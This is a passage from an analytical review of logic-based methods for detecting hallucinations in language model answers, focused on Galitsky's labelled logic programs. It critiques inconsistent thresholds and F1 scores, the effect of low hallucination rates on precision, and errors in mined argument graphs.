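The graph can reject the claim about cracks only if something outside the answer attacks it, such as the report's statement that the piers are in good condition. If the two contradictory statements attack each other, the grounded result leaves both undecided, so the designer has to give the report priority by allowing only its attack. By then, an ordinary entailment check has already found the error. The solver can still work out how rejecting the claim affects the rest of the argument, though whether "no longer safe" is also rejected depends on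 how the chosen framework treats support.

### Labelled logic programs

Galitsky (2026), in *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification*, proposes rejecting hallucinations with a *labelled logic program*, a set of facts and if-then rules that carry extra information. For a medical answer, the process has five steps:

1. A program extracts the claims and writes them in logical form. For example, infection(p) means that patient p has an infection.
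2. It labels each claim with its time, source, role in the argument and a range of confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.8.
3. It adds rules, such as one that predicts a complication if a patient has an infection and a weak immune system.
4. It tests the claim in several ways. One test checks whether the infection came before the complication, another looks for exceptions such as preventive treatment, and a third checks whether the confidence is too low.
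5. It combines the results into a verdict, such as "unreliable", with the reasons.

In Galitsky's experiments, four logic modules each estimated the probability that an answer's central claim was defeated, and the program took a weighted average. In the January preprint, an answer counted as a hallucination if this average exceeded 0.5. In the version published in May, the threshold was 0.9, yet all the F1 scores are the same, even though a higher threshold would normally change which answers the program flags. Both versions include an example with a defeat probability of 0.72, which counts as a hallucination only under the January threshold.

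The labels also include weights based on how prominent a statement is in its sentence. In "The bridge is unsafe because inspectors found cracks", the claim is the main part and the evidence is secondary, so the claim gets a weight of 0.6 and the evidence 0.4. The weights reflect sentence structure, not how well the cracks support the claim. Galitsky tuned the weights to improve the program's performance, so the results may be too favourable if the tuning and test data were the same.

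The table shows the F1 scores for detecting hallucinations. "Weighted" means that the program used the prominence weights.

| Test set | Plain logic | Plain logic, weighted | Arguments | Arguments, weighted | Labelled program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Medical questions | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Entailment questions | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
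| Patients' descriptions of symptoms | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The labelled program scored highest on the first three sets, though its lead on the entailment questions was only 0.01. It did worse than plain logic on the patients' descriptions, which Galitsky designed to be difficult. The preprint's text gives 0.52 for this set, but its table gives 0.33. In both versions, the discussion also attributes scores to the labelled program that the table lists under arguments.

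Twelve specialists also judged answers, and their accuracy rose from 67% without help to 83% with the program's full report. But the report included the program's own estimate, and the specialists always saw it on their second look at an answer, so the study doesn't show that the logical explanations themselves caused the improvement.

### When hallucinations are rare

Each of the first three test sets contained 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, about 20 of them hallucinated. Galitsky created the hallucinations by adding random details that did not fit, such as incompatible symptoms. Many real hallucinations are harder to notice because they fit their context, as two invented cracks would in an argument that a bridge is unsafe. Success on inserted errors may not carry over to real ones. Lin and colleagues' program for peer reviews, for example, did well on inserted errors but raised many false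 alarms on real reviews.

The comparisons are also fragile because there are few hallucinations. A program that finds 16 of the 20 and raises 5 false alarms has an F1 of 0.78. Finding one more and raising two fewer false alarms would increase its F1 to 0.85, a gain equal to the difference between weighted arguments and the labelled program on common misconceptions.

Rarity has a larger effect on how many flags are right. Suppose that a detector is right on 90% of the hallucinated answers and 90% of the correct ones. It will find 18 of the 20 hallucinations, but it will also flag 98 of the 980 correct answers. Only 18 of its 116 flags, or 16%, are right. The same detector looks very different at other rates:

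| Hallucinations per 1,000 answers | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The first row matters because Galitsky puts the natural rate in the original data below 5 in 1,000. Such a detector could still help someone decide what to read, since checking 116 answers is much less work than checking 1,000. But a system that automatically rejected every flagged answer would discard 98 correct answers to remove 18 hallucinations. For four out of five flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most 4 of the 980 correct answers.

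This makes the published scores hard to interpret. Galitsky's earlier paper, *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification*, presented in December 2025, reports the same scores for arguments (0.72, 0.77 and 0.68) on test sets with the same names and sizes, but describes half of the answers as hallucinated, not 2%. A detector with a precision and recall of 0.72 on balanced data wrongly flags 28% of correct answers. If only 2% of the answers were hallucinated, its precision would fall to 0.05 and its F1 to 0.09. Identical scores at both rates are very unlikely, so at least one paper probably describes its test sets incorrectly.

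The hallucination rate also changes what counts as a good score. On balanced data, a program that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.67, so 0.68 on the entailment questions would be almost worthless. The GPT-5 baseline in the earlier paper scored between 0.49 and 0.61, worse than flagging every answer on all three sets. If only 2% of answers were hallucinated, flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.04, and 0.68 would be impressive.

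### Errors in the graph

A solver applies its rules consistently, but it does not check whether the graph is right. In the example with A, B and C, suppose a mining program finds each attack 60% of the time. The solver will wrongly reject A whenever the program finds B's attack but misses C's, which happens 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). Without C, the solver should reject A, but it would accept A the 40% of the time that the program misses B's attack. Real error rates may be higher, because attacks are among the hardest relations to identify.

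A link can also represent a real objection that gives no reason to think the claim false. In the carbon tax debate, the attacking argument is that the tax raises costs for households and firms. That is a reason to oppose the tax, but it doesn't show that the tax fails to reduce emissions. The calculation still lowers the claim's strength because of it. A system that checks facts this way would need to separate objections to a policy from evidence against a factual claim.

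Generated rules cause similar problems. In one of Galitsky's examples, a language model writes a rule that allows the conclusion "gout" only if a patient has asymmetric joint inflammation and high uric acid. If the description doesn't mention uric acid, the solver can't reach that conclusion, even if the patient has gout. Galitsky's later system, the labelled logic program, marks a diagnosis "unconfirmed" whether the rules contradict it or merely fail to support it, so that verdict alone doesn't justify calling the diagnosis false.

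Using the same model for every step makes these errors harder to catch. If a model wrongly believes that a symptom rules out gout, it may leave gout out of its answer, write a rule that excludes it and give a low score to any argument for gout. The solver will then find the answer consistent with the rules.
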